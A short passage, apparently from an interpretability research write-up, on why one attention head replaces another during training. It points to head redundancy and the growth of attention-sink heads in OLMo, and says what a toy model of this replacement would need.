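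Redundancy may explain how one head replaces another. If two heads can do the same job, the loss depends mainly on their combined output, so training can shift the work from one to the other with little change in the loss. Something else then has to cause the first head to stop doing that job, and this may be the formation of attention sinks. In OLMo, the number of attention-sink heads grew from 11 to 202 out of 256, mostly long after the induction heads had formed. A toy model of replacement would therefore need at least two interchangeable heads and a second task that lowers the loss if one of them switches to it.
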